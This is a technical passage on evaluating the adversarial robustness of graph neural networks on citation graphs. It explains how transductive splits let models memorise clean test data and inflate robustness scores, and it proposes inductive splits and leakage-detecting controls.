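If a classifier's output never changes, its $p$ is 1, which forces every $h_q$ to be 1. The minimum is the sum of all the $\tilde{t}_q$, which is also 1, so the certificate holds for any number of added or removed links. In the six-paper example, the storing defence would receive an unlimited certificate for the correct label of paper 3 and for the wrong label of paper 5. Its certified accuracy would be three out of four, the same as its clean accuracy.

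In practice, the experimenter must estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies, which limits the certificate. Gosch and colleagues used 100,000 copies and a 5% significance level. If all 100,000 votes agree, the standard exact lower bound on $p$ for a single node is $0.05^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99997. The table shows the results of the calculation above for added links, with the same noise settings.

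| Share of votes on the clean graph | 1 added link | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.99997 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Exactly 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With these settings, the estimated certificate covers at most six added links for any model, even a classifier that never changes its output. The noise and the number of copies set this limit.

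The noise also favours models that ignore links. On the full Cora graph, it would leave about 2,170 of the 5,429 real links and add about 36,600 false ones. When Gosch and colleagues certified inductively trained models on CiteSeer, the noise alone reduced a GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%, and its certified accuracy against three added links was 1.7%. For a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD, certified accuracy was 71.2% without an attack and 70.7% against three added links. The GPRGNN had not seen the test papers, so leakage does not explain its result, but a model with memorised predictions could obtain a similar certificate on a transductive split.

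The 2022 remark by Scholten and colleagues about remembered training data, mentioned earlier, comes from a paper on smoothing certificates, *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*.

Attacking the certificate doesn't reveal the leak either. *EvA* includes a search for link changes that reduce the number of nodes with certified predictions. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget brought certified accuracy below the accuracy of an MLP, while the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. That is a serious weakness in a model that uses links, but the search couldn't reduce the number of certified predictions in a model whose predictions stay the same when links change.

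### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each node a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set includes the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The experimenter scores the true label of each node in a separate calibration set, then picks a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. A new node's label set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold.

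An attack can push the true label's score below the threshold. Robust versions allow for the largest drop that a certificate permits, which usually makes the sets larger. If a model ignores links, each score is the same in every noisy copy, so an exact certificate would add no labels to any set. The model would appear reliable and precise whether its scores came from general knowledge of the texts or from stored predictions.

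Zargarbashi and Bojchevski state in an appendix that their graph experiments used the flawed setting. Following earlier work, they trained the model and computed the calibration scores on the clean graph before allowing changes to the test nodes. Citing Gosch and colleagues, they present their graph results only to compare their method with other conformal methods.

This limit is reasonable, since the results can still show which method gives smaller prediction sets under the same assumptions. But they don't show how well any method would protect predictions for new papers. An inductive test would need more than a new split, because attacked test nodes can affect calibration nodes through links and change the scores used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski leave that problem to future work.

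### More random splits

Repeating an experiment on different random splits guards against a lucky choice of labelled nodes. This matters on Cora, where a model may learn from only 140 labels. But a new transductive split changes only which nodes are labelled and which are scored. The model still trains on the same full matrices $X$ and $A$.

Gosch and colleagues used 40 labelled nodes per class. Splitting the full Cora graph this way would leave 2,428 of the 2,708 papers for testing. Any given paper would be a test paper in about 90% of splits, but its clean text and links would be in the training graph in every split.

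Averaging therefore preserves the inflation. Let $H_k$ be the robust accuracy that a model would reach on split $k$ without help from the clean test data, and let $L_k$ be the extra accuracy from leakage. Over $K$ splits, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H_k + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k.$$

Averaging over more splits makes the result more precise, but it doesn't reduce the effect of leakage. If leakage adds 8 points on every split, it also adds 8 points to the average of 100 splits.

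The near-flat GPRGNN results had small error margins. On Cora, the margin was 1.5 points on the clean graph and 1.2 points after PR-BCD had changed as many links as the graph contained. These margins show that the result was repeatable, but it would also be repeatable if the leak were present every time.

### Clean accuracy as a warning sign

Robust image classifiers often lose some accuracy on unaltered images. A similar loss on a citation graph would be a useful sign that a model had stopped using links, but training on pseudo-labels can hide this loss. In the distillation experiments described earlier, only the MLP trained on Cora's true labels lost accuracy, while the distilled MLP matched its teacher.

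This also affects how Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise robustness. They plot accuracy against the attacker's budget and measure the area between that curve and the accuracy of an ordinary MLP. They stop where the curve falls below the MLP, because discarding the links would then be the better defence. This assumes that discarding the links greatly reduces clean accuracy. The distilled MLP would stay 21 points above the ordinary one at every budget, so its curve would never reach the stopping point.

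Unchanged clean accuracy isn't proof of a leak. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to link changes among the defences they tested; the more accurate models also tended to be more robust. In inductive tests on CiteSeer by Gosch and colleagues, a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD reached 73.7% on the clean graph, 1.7 points more than an ordinary GCN, and 70.1% when LR-BCD could change 25% of the links. A defence without a leak should therefore have good accuracy on both the clean and attacked graphs, but a leaky defence can too.

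### Ordinary models in the transductive setting

Not every transductive evasion result is badly inflated, as the GCN figures from *EvA* showed earlier. The table adds the intermediate budgets, the paper's margins and an ordinarily trained GPRGNN, again on Cora-ML under PR-BCD.

| Model | 1% of links | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.5% ± 1.7 | 77.3% ± 1.6 | 71.9% ± 1.8 | 65.5% ± 1.7 |
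| GPRGNN | 78.7% ± 3.2 | 75.9% ± 3.7 | 69.8% ± 5.1 | 62.2% ± 7.5 |

GPRGNN lost 16.5 points of accuracy between the 1% and 10% budgets, slightly more than the GCN. At a 15% budget, three attacks reduced the GCN's accuracy to 58.7–60.8% and GPRGNN's to 53.0–55.2%. GPRGNN's results varied too much between splits to show that it was the weaker model. But although it had also seen the clean test papers, it was far from perfectly robust.

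GPRGNN is the more informative case because the same type of network produced the near-flat curves. Its accuracy on Cora-ML was almost 20 points higher with pseudo-labels and adversarial training at a budget of 25% than with ordinary training at 10%. The two experiments used different splits, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Both models had access to the clean test data, but only training with pseudo-labels and adversarial attacks strongly favored ignoring the links.

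## Splits that keep test nodes out of training, and what they change

Stronger attacks, certificates and extra transductive splits all leave the clean test papers in the training graph. An inductive split keeps them out until training ends. The experimenter then adds them to the graph and lets the attacker alter it.

### The procedure in order

Gosch and colleagues used these steps on Cora, Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed:

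1. Draw 20 nodes per class as labelled training nodes and another 20 per class for validation.
2. Set aside 10% of all nodes for testing. This sample is stratified, meaning that each topic has the same share of the test set as of the whole graph.
3. Delete the validation and test nodes, along with every link that touches one of them. The other nodes form the training graph, most of them without labels.
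4. Train on this graph. Pseudo-labels cover only its nodes and come from a model that has seen nothing else.
5. During training, add the validation nodes back with their links, attack the enlarged graph, and use the loss on the validation nodes to decide when to stop.
6. After training, add the test nodes with their links, attack the graph again and score the model on the test nodes.

On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes in seven classes, this split gives 140 labelled training nodes, 140 validation nodes, 281 test nodes and 2,249 unlabelled training nodes.

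Step 3 makes the split inductive by removing the test nodes from the training graph. If only their labels were hidden, or the nodes were only left out of the loss, a GCN would still mix their features into the predictions for their neighbours. With the nodes removed, the model has no clean version of them to memorize, so the argument that memorization gives perfect robustness no longer applies.

A random tenth of Cora is an imperfect stand-in for new papers, because a new paper cites older work but has no citations yet, whereas a randomly chosen test paper may have many citations from papers in the training graph. For the larger arXiv graph, Gosch and colleagues used the dataset's own split, which divides papers by date.

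### Nested graphs in later work

*EvA* uses the same idea and describes it as three nested graphs. The model trains on the smallest graph, the validation graph adds nodes to it, and the test graph is the complete dataset. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also kept all validation and test nodes out of the training graph, citing the transductive pitfall.

The three papers divide the nodes differently. The last row of the table gives an estimate of how many of Cora-ML's links remain for training. The estimate assumes that a link is kept only if both its nodes are, and that the hidden nodes are a random sample.

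| | Gosch and colleagues | *EvA* | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training nodes | 20 per class | 10% of nodes | 50 per class |
| Validation nodes | 20 per class | 10% of nodes | 50 per class |
| Test nodes | 10%, stratified | 10%, random | 20% of each class (60% on PubMed) |
| Cora-ML links left for training | 72% | 49–64% | 46% |

*EvA* gives a range because its stated shares add up to only 90%, with 10% each for training, validation and testing and 60% unlabelled. The test set does seem to be a tenth of the graph, because the paper averages over five splits and a reported accuracy of 37.65% matches 529 correct predictions out of 1,405, the total for five test sets of 281 nodes.

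*EvA* draws its labelled nodes at random, on the grounds that this is more realistic than taking an equal number from each class. It also sets the budget as a percentage of all links that touch an attacked node, whereas Gosch and colleagues use a percentage of half the summed degrees of the attacked nodes. For a random tenth of Cora-ML, a 10% budget therefore allows about 150 changes under *EvA*'definition and about 80 under Gosch and colleagues'.

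Zheng and colleagues raised the memory problem for attacks that inject new nodes in 2021, in the *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, which is older than all three. The problem is especially clear for these attacks. If the clean graph is known and only the attacker adds to it, a defence can recover the original graph exactly by deleting every node it hasn't seen before, but the same rule would also delete every genuine new paper.

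### How PR-BCD and LR-BCD choose their changes

The inductive results depend on which attack the experimenter runs in steps 4 to 6. PR-BCD stores a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of nodes in a matrix $P$, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete change. The attacked graph is

$$\tilde{A} = A + (\mathbf{1} - 2A) \odot P,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For an unlinked pair the new entry is $P_{ij}$, and for a linked pair it is $1 - P_{ij}$, so the same number can describe adding a link or removing one.

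Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and a large graph has far too many to handle at once. PR-BCD therefore works on a random block of 500,000 pairs. In each round it

1. moves the numbers in the block in the direction that increases the model's errors,
2. replaces them with the closest set of numbers that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the budget $\Delta$, and
3. discards the pairs whose numbers have fallen to zero, or at least the lower half of the block, and draws new pairs in their place.

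After 400 rounds, the attack returns to its best result and refines it for another 100 rounds without drawing new pairs. It then treats the numbers as probabilities and samples a definite set of changes.

LR-BCD uses a greedy shortcut in the second step, because finding the closest set of numbers that also respects a separate limit at every node is hard. It sorts the proposed changes from highest to lowest and accepts each one in full if it fits within the remaining global budget and the remaining local budgets at both ends.

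Suppose papers $u$, $v$ and $w$ have 4, 2 and 2 links, so their local budgets are 2, 1 and 1, and the global budget is 2. The proposed changes are $u$–$v$ with a value of 0.9, $v$–$w$ with 0.8 and $u$–$w$ with 0.7. The first two would fit if only the global budget applied. LR-BCD accepts $u$–$v$, which uses up $v$'s budget, then skips $v$–$w$ and accepts $u$–$w$.

The local limits matter because PR-BCD tends to concentrate its changes on a few nodes. On Cora-ML, with budgets of 10% and 25%, Gosch and colleagues found that most of the nodes it successfully attacked had received more changes than they originally had links. When they ran LR-BCD with unlimited local budgets, it did about as much damage as PR-BCD. The full LR-BCD is therefore weaker because of its local limits, not its greedy shortcut.

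Both attacks also need far less memory than the one Xu and colleagues used for the first adversarial training on links, which stores a number for every pair of nodes. On arXiv's 170,000 nodes, that attack would take several terabytes, while adversarial training with LR-BCD took less than 20 gigabytes.

### Adversarial training on papers the model has not seen

The table compares an ordinary GCN, the Soft Median defence and a GPRGNN that uses both self-training and adversarial training, all on inductive splits. Soft Median replaces the weighted sum over a node's neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so one unusual neighbour has less influence. Gosch and colleagues treated it as the best existing defence. The attack is PR-BCD with a 25% budget, and the GPRGNN was trained against the same attack with a 20% budget.

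| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | Soft Median, clean | Soft Median, attacked | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 79.9% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 38.0% | 81.7% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| CiteSeer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 72.9% | 52.6% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 39.3% | not tested | not tested | 80.4% | 68.8% |

GPRGNN beat Soft Median by 12 to 14 points under attack and was at least as accurate as the GCN on clean graphs. Because the test nodes were kept out of training, none of this advantage comes from training on them. GPRGNN was still far from perfectly robust, losing 13.6 points on Cora and 11.6 on PubMed under attack.

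Gosch and colleagues conclude that the choice of training attack matters, because a model trained against one attack resists that attack better than a model trained against the other does. Their results support this on CiteSeer but not on the other graphs.

| Graph | Trained against | Clean | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LR-BCD | 82.4% | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| Cora | PR-BCD | 79.9% | 72.1% | 66.3% |
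| Cora-ML | LR-BCD | 83.3% | 74.4% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 82.5% | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| CiteSeer | LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| CiteSeer | PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |
| PubMed | LR-BCD | 80.5% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| PubMed | PR-BCD | 80.4% | 76.3% | 68.8% |

On Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, training against PR-BCD gave the higher score under both attacks. The leads under LR-BCD are only about 2 points, within the margins of error, but they give no evidence of a matching effect. A simpler reading is that PR-BCD training makes GPRGNN rely less on links, which helps against any attack on links but lowers clean accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

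The arXiv results partly address whether adversarial training helps without pseudo-labels on unseen nodes, which the four smaller graphs leave open. Every training paper on arXiv has a label, so no training nodes needed pseudo-labels. Under LR-BCD with a 10% budget, adversarial training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's score from 52.3% to 53.5%. Under PR-BCD at the same budget, an ordinary GPRGNN scored 50.3%, one trained against LR-BCD scored 48.4%, and one trained against PR-BCD scored 44.4%. Adversarial training alone can therefore reduce robustness in an inductive test too, at least on a graph this large and at a budget above the 5% used in training.

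### A flat curve without leakage

On a transductive split, GPRGNN's accuracy hardly changed however many links the attacker altered. Lai and colleagues got equally flat results on inductive splits, using robustness certificates instead of attacks.

They started from randomized smoothing, the voting method described earlier. To certify against added links, they removed each real link with probability 0.6 and added each missing one with probability 0.2. A noisy copy of Cora-ML has roughly 3,200 real links and 788,000 false ones. A smoothed GCN scored 14.0% on such copies, about the same as guessing among seven classes.

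AuditVotes repairs each copy before the GCN classifies it. It scores every pair of papers by the similarity of their texts, removes links between dissimilar papers and adds links between similar ones. In the best-performing version, a small network learns which words matter for this similarity by predicting links in the training graph. AuditVotes also discards votes in which the GCN had low confidence. With both steps, certified accuracy against 20 added links was 71.3% on Cora-ML, 72.6% on CiteSeer and 80.0% on PubMed. On CiteSeer and PubMed, certified accuracy was the same for every attack size tested, including no attack.

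With about 250 false links for every real one, the links that the repair keeps must depend almost entirely on the texts, so twenty more false links make no difference. The classifier is in effect using a text-similarity graph instead of the citation graph, and this works on papers that neither the GCN nor the repair network saw in training.

DiffSP, the diffusion-based repair method that trained on the whole clean graph, was not tested this way. This test shows that a learned repair step can do well on unseen papers, but not how much DiffSP gained from leakage, because the two methods repair graphs differently.

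### Comparing transductive and inductive scores

On Cora, the transductive GPRGNN fell from 82.0% to 81.6% under PR-BCD with a 25% budget, while the inductive one fell from 79.9% to 66.3%. Other things changed along with the split, so the 15-point difference under attack can't be taken as the size of the leak.

The transductive and inductive models differed in the training budget discussed earlier, which was 100% of the links for the transductive model and 20% for the inductive one. The attacked nodes also differed. The transductive test covered every paper outside the training and validation sets, nearly nine-tenths of the graph, while the inductive test covered one-tenth. The inductive model also trained on a smaller graph, which could make it a worse classifier before any attack, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

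*EvA* offers a closer comparison because it tested normally trained models in both settings, using the same dataset, random sampling and the same attack. The table shows their accuracy on Cora-ML under PR-BCD.

| Model | Setting | 1% of links | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Transductive | 79.5% | 77.3% | 71.9% | 65.5% |
| GCN | Inductive | 76.4% | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| GPRGNN | Transductive | 78.7% | 75.9% | 69.8% | 62.2% |
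| GPRGNN | Inductive | 75.0% | 71.7% | 64.8% | 57.9% |

For the GCN, the gap between settings grows from 3.0 points at the smallest budget to 7.0 at the largest. The attack has little effect with 1% of links changed, so most of the initial gap is probably the ordinary benefit of training on a fuller graph that includes the test papers. The 4 points added as the attack grows are more likely to come from leakage, but they could also come partly from the budget formula, which allows more changes per attacked node when the attacked nodes are a smaller share of the graph. For GPRGNN, the gap ranges from 3.7 to 5.0 points without growing steadily, and its scores vary so much between splits that even this pattern is uncertain.

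For models that don't use pseudo-labels, moving to an inductive split lowers accuracy by a few points rather than fifteen. This fits the earlier finding that access to the clean graph matters mainly when training rewards memorizing it.

An inductive split also does not prevent weak attacks from making a model look more robust than it is. At a 10% budget, *EvA*'s evolutionary search lowered the inductive GCN to 42.0%, 16.5 points below its score under PR-BCD. For this model, the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of split. The 66.3% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora is likewise only an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it.

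### What can still leak

After an inductive split, a model could still restore the clean links among the training papers if it memorised them during training, just as the operator of a citation database could restore them from old records. An attack may therefore use part of its budget on changes that a defence could undo. When a random 10% of the nodes are test nodes, 81% of all node pairs contain no test node.

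*EvA* searches only over changes with at least one end among the attacked nodes, both in its starting candidates and in the changes it introduces later. One reason the paper gives is that a model could easily reverse changes between two training nodes by memorisation. This rule limits only the search, and the threat model still permits the attacker to change any pair within the budget.

The same rule makes the search more efficient against a model with no stored graph. Combined with a second rule, which stops targeting nodes the model already misclassifies, it lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 48.3% to 42.0% at a 10% budget but made almost no difference at 1%.

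PR-BCD, as Gosch and colleagues ran it, searches all node pairs, including those between training nodes. This probably inflates scores very little, because the attack follows the gradients of the model under test, and those gradients don't favor changes that have no effect on the model's output.

Near-duplicate papers are a second possible route for leakage. If a test paper has almost the same text as a training paper, such as a conference version of the same work, a network that has memorised the training paper's pseudo-label will probably give the test paper the same label, whatever the attacker does to its links. The test paper would count as unseen under the split, even though the model had effectively seen it. For Squirrel, a graph known to contain duplicated nodes, Gosch and colleagues used a version without them. They don't describe doing this for the citation graphs, so their results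 don't show whether duplicates matter there.

Even choosing which nodes to include uses a little information about the test nodes' links. Gosch and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of the full graph, so every test node has at least one link. This gives the model almost no information about any particular node.

### What the split costs

Removing nodes also leaves the remaining nodes with fewer links. In the Cora-ML split by Gosch and colleagues, about 85% of nodes stay in the training graph, but only about 72% of links do. The average node in that graph has 4.8 links instead of 5.7.

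Keeping test nodes out of training removes many more links when the test set is large. Lai and colleagues put 60% of PubMed's nodes in the test set. Only about 15% of the links would then remain for training. Each remaining node would have fewer than two links on average, and the average would be more than twice as high at test time. A low score on such a split could reflect poor training data as well as poor robustness.

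A small test set avoids this problem but makes the scores less precise. The test set for Cora has about 250 papers. If a model classifies 70% of them correctly, and the papers are treated as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{250}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from about 64% to 76%. On PubMed, with nearly 2,000 test papers, the standard error is about 1 point.

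Gosch and colleagues averaged over three splits, which reduces the error on Cora to about 1.7 points. They report a smaller standard error of 0.9 points for the 66.3% result, but a standard error estimated from three values is unreliable. With the usual correction for such a small sample, a 95% interval around 66.3% would extend 3.9 points in each direction.

Scores for what appears to be the same experiment differ between the paper's main comparison and an appendix. On CiteSeer, under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD scores 70.1% in the main comparison and 64.6% in the appendix. The ordinary GCN scores 45.3% in one and 41.7% in the other.

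The main conclusions hold despite this much noise. The adversarially trained GPRGNN was 22 points more robust than the GCN on Cora, and its lead on the other graphs was similar or larger. Establishing differences of 2 or 3 points between defences on Cora or CiteSeer would take many more splits.

Results for attacks on individually chosen nodes need even more caution. Lai and colleagues report that AuditVotes kept 83.3% accuracy on Cora-ML when the attacker could change five links per node. They attacked 30 nodes, so 25 predictions were correct, and the standard error of the accuracy is about 7 percentage points.

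### Adoption since 2023

Inductive tests have become more common, but they aren't standard. *EvA* used them as its main setting in 2025 and reported transductive results in an appendix. Lei and colleagues used them the same year for evasion attacks when comparing GNNs with language models. In 2026, Lai and colleagues used them for certificates, where they say earlier work had focused mainly on the transductive setting.

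Other recent papers still alter a graph that the model was trained on. Luo and colleagues tested DiffSP that way in 2025, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* did so in 2026. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also used the transductive setting in their 2025 work on conformal prediction, although they cited the flaw.

That last case suggests that lack of awareness isn't the only obstacle, because both researchers also co-wrote *EvA* with two others. They kept the old setting in the conformal paper to compare with existing methods. Anyone who switches to an inductive split has to rerun the older methods for that comparison, as Lai and colleagues did with the smoothing methods they built on.

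## Controls that detect leakage in a reported result

Many published robustness scores still come from transductive tests. The six controls in the table can help a reader judge how much such a score depends on clean test data. A control is marked "published" if researchers have run it on graph models, and "inferred" if it follows from their results but is still a proposal.

| Control | Status | What a reviewer needs |
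|---|---|---|
| Record of what each stage read | Inferred from disclosures in separate papers | The paper, preferably the code too |
| Storing defence as an extra row | Defence published, use as a row inferred | Clean accuracy figures |
| Self-training and adversarial training switched separately | Published; equal pseudo-labels for every baseline inferred | Retraining |
| Attack on seen and unseen test nodes | Split published for clean graphs, attack and subtraction inferred | Retraining |
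| MLP trained on the model's pseudo-labels | Published, but not as a check for leakage | The model's predictions, and retraining for unseen nodes |
| All links removed or randomised | Inferred | The trained weights |

### A record of what each stage read

The record has one line for each stage of the experiment, such as pretraining, pseudo-labelling, graph repair, main training and the choice of settings. Each line states whether the stage read the test nodes' features, their links or any predictions on them, and whether the attacker had already altered that data.

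Gosch and colleagues sorted eight papers by learning setting and type of attack, with one entry per paper. This is too coarse, because a classifier can train inductively on a graph that a repair network has already learned in full. The table shows how four works would appear in a more detailed record.

| Work | Stage | Test data it read | Clean-graph leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Training | None | No |
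| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | Training and calibration | Clean features and links | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Repair network | Clean features and links | Yes |
| *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* | Pseudo-labelling and link prediction | Features and links the attacker may already have altered | No |

The record has to name the nodes as well as the stage. Luo and colleagues describe DiffSP as learning the distribution of clean graphs, which would also be true if the network had trained only on other graphs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski are more helpful because they name both stages that used the clean graph.

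The warning sign is a stage that read clean test data before the attack and passed on trained weights, pseudo-labels or a stored graph. Flagging the method in the last row of the table would be a false alarm. It predicts missing links, spreads labels along links and then applies self-training, so test nodes can enter at several steps, but it defends against poisoning and none of those steps requires a clean copy of the graph. Using clean test data to choose among a few settings is also only a weak warning sign, because the choice carries too little information to store a graph. Even a genuine warning shows only that the model could have used the data.

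### The storing defence as an extra row

The storing defence returns the same predictions whatever the attacker does, so its score at every attack budget is the clean accuracy of the ordinary model it uses. A reviewer can therefore add it to a results table without running anything. For the transductive GPRGNN on Cora, its row would be 82.0% throughout, slightly above the trained network's scores under attack.

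If the control defence that stores information from the clean graph wins, the protocol can't distinguish robustness from memorisation. This control will win most transductive evasion tests, because a real defence can only beat it by being more accurate under attack than the ordinary model is on the clean graph. Its win is evidence of a flaw in the test, but doesn't show that any particular defence in the table relied on memorisation, since that defence may have stored very little.

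In an inductive test, the defence that stores the clean graph may keep only the training graph, so it can restore the original links between training nodes but can't check links to new nodes. If it still does much better than a plain GCN, the attack is probably wasting changes on pairs of training nodes. The search in *EvA* requires each change to involve a node under attack, which would largely prevent this.

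A reviewer can cause a false alarm by giving the storing defence more information than the protocol allows. In a poisoning test, for example, the other defences receive the altered graph, so the storing defence must store that graph rather than the clean one.

### Self-training and adversarial training switched separately

The four-way comparison by Gosch and colleagues is the model for this control. A complete version would also give every baseline the same pseudo-labels. Otherwise a defence may outperform the baselines because of its extra training targets.

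In their inductive comparison, Soft Median was trained without pseudo-labels, so GPRGNN's 12-point lead over it on Cora combines the effects of the network, the pseudo-labels and the adversarial training. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) partly avoids this problem by testing its defence with both ordinary and self-trained classifiers.

In a transductive test, leakage is a likely explanation if most of the gain remains without adversarial training and the defence's lead shrinks when the baselines use the same pseudo-labels. But self-training can produce most of the gain even without leakage. In the inductive tests on Cora, under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, self-training supplied 6.2 of the 7.5 points that APPNP gained from self-training and adversarial training together. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* attributes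 such gains to better generalisation from a larger training set.

Comparing two models would help to show whether a gain in robustness comes from pseudo-labels for the test papers or from having more training targets. Cora's standard split has 1,000 test papers and another 1,068 unlabelled papers. An experimenter could train one model with pseudo-labels for the test papers and another with pseudo-labels for 1,000 of the others, so that both have the same number of targets. If the first were more robust on the test papers, the likely reason would be that it trained with pseudo-labels for those particular papers. This comparison wouldn't detect every leak, because both models would still train on a graph containing the test papers' features and links.

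### Attack on seen and unseen test nodes

The most direct control trains a model with half of the test nodes present and half absent, then attacks both halves. On Cora it could work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 test papers and hide a random 500 of them, with all their links, before any stage of training.
2. Train the defence and a plain GCN on what remains. Pseudo-labels, repair networks and settings may use only this smaller graph.
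3. Restore the hidden papers and their links.
4. Attack the 500 seen papers and the 500 unseen papers in separate runs, each starting from the complete clean graph.
5. For each model and each half, subtract accuracy under attack from clean accuracy.

Hiding 500 papers removes about a third of Cora's links from training. Zhang and colleagues hid various shares of the test data, up to half, in clean graphs. Averaged over five datasets, GNN accuracy on the hidden nodes stayed about the same as the share grew, and the accuracy of distilled MLPs fell slightly.

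Each half needs a separate attack run because a joint attack could use most of its budget on whichever half is easier to harm, which would exaggerate the gap. Both halves also need the same budget per node. With a budget of 10% of half the summed degrees, an attacker could make about 100 changes in each half of the Cora test set. If the experimenter hid only a fifth of the test nodes and allowed the same number of changes in each run, unseen nodes would face four times as many changes per node as seen ones.

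The table works through the calculation with invented numbers.

| Model | Loss on seen nodes | Loss on unseen nodes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1 point | 14 points | 13 points |
| Plain GCN | 30 points | 31 points | 1 point |
| Defence's gap minus GCN's gap | | | 12 points |

By this estimate, having the test nodes in training reduced the accuracy drop by 12 points more for the defence than for the GCN. A difference clearly above zero indicates leakage.

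#### Why subtract the GCN's gap

Unseen nodes may be easier or harder to classify for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, one half may contain more difficult papers, or the missing links may have affected training. The GCN's gap gives an estimate of these effects.

The correction can also increase the estimate. In *Distilling Graph Geometry*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' seen-and-unseen test on clean graphs with ten random seeds. On Cora, a distilled MLP scored 78.97% on seen papers and 73.21% on unseen ones, a gap of 5.76 points. Its GNN teacher scored 79.16% on seen papers and 81.03% on unseen ones, a gap of −1.87 points. Subtracting the teacher's negative gap raises the estimate for the MLP to 7.63 points.

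The subtraction assumes that whatever causes the GCN's gap adds the same number of points to the defence's loss. If the effect were proportional instead, the defence's loss would rise only from 1 point to 1.03, because the GCN's rises from 30 to 31. Almost all of the defence's 13-point gap would then count as leakage. The choice of assumption makes little difference here, but it would matter if the GCN's gap were large.

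The subtraction also assumes that the GCN hasn't gained from seeing the test nodes. If it has, subtracting removes some real leakage. The attack must also work equally well on both halves. If it fails on the seen half because of gradient masking, for instance, the result will look like memorization.

There is also a blind spot. If $C$ is clean accuracy, $R$ is accuracy under attack, and $s$ and $u$ mark the seen and unseen halves, the gap in losses is

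$$(C_u - R_u) - (C_s - R_s) = (R_s - R_u) - (C_s - C_u).$$

A model that ignores links has $R = C$ in both halves, so its gap is zero however much it has memorised. The distilled MLP would pass this check, even though it classified seen papers much better than unseen ones. The reviewer should therefore repeat the subtraction using $R$ alone. In the invented example, both subtractions give 12 points if each model's clean accuracy is the same on both halves.

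A gap can also reflect a real ability, such as restoring old links from trusted records. Calling this a flaw in the defence would be a mistake, but the score on seen papers still wouldn't apply to new ones.

#### Sampling error and the number of splits

Suppose that the attack only turns correct predictions into wrong ones. If it does so for a share $p$ of $n$ papers, the standard error of the loss is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 papers in each half, the four losses in the example have standard errors of 0.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.1 points. Treating them as independent, the standard error of the 12-point result is

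$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1.6^2 + 2.0^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% interval from one split would run from about 5.5 to 18.5 points. This interval is approximate because the true error is smaller if the two models fail on the same papers and larger if the attack harms groups of linked papers together. The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs.

Results from several splits include these effects. In the inductive tests by Gosch and colleagues, the adversarially trained GPRGNN led the GCN by 22.2 points on Cora and 31.0 on Cora-ML under PR-BCD at 25%. The standard errors over three splits were 1.4 and 4.9 points, which multiplied by $\sqrt{3}$ give standard deviations between splits of about 2.4 and 8.5 points. These figures are only a rough guide because they describe leads between models, not seen-and-unseen gaps. The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval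 for a standard deviation of 3.3, which comes from sampling alone, and for the Cora-ML standard deviation of 8.5.

| Splits | Standard deviation of 3.3 points | Standard deviation of 8.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.2 | ±21.1 |
| 5 | ±4.1 | ±10.6 |
| 10 | ±2.4 | ±6.1 |
| 20 | ±1.5 | ±4.0 |

Three splits may be too few to distinguish a 12-point effect from zero, but five should be enough, even with the larger spread. A 2-point effect would require about 13 splits with the smaller spread and about 70 with the larger one.

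### An MLP trained on the model's pseudo-labels

This control tests how much of a model's performance could come from matching texts to stored predictions. The experimenter collects the model's predictions on the clean training graph, trains an MLP to reproduce them from the text alone, and scores the MLP on seen and unseen papers. The experimenter doesn't need to attack the graph, because changing links can't affect the MLP's predictions.

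The table gives reference values from the two distillation studies. It shows accuracy on seen papers minus accuracy on unseen papers, in percentage points, before and after subtracting the same difference for the GNN teacher.

| Graph | Study | Distilled MLP | GNN teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Zhang and colleagues | 5.57 | −2.55 | 8.12 |
| Cora | Chen and colleagues | 5.76 | −1.87 | 7.63 |
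| CiteSeer | Zhang and colleagues | 0.03 | −1.71 | 1.74 |
| CiteSeer | Chen and colleagues | 0.75 | −1.35 | 2.10 |
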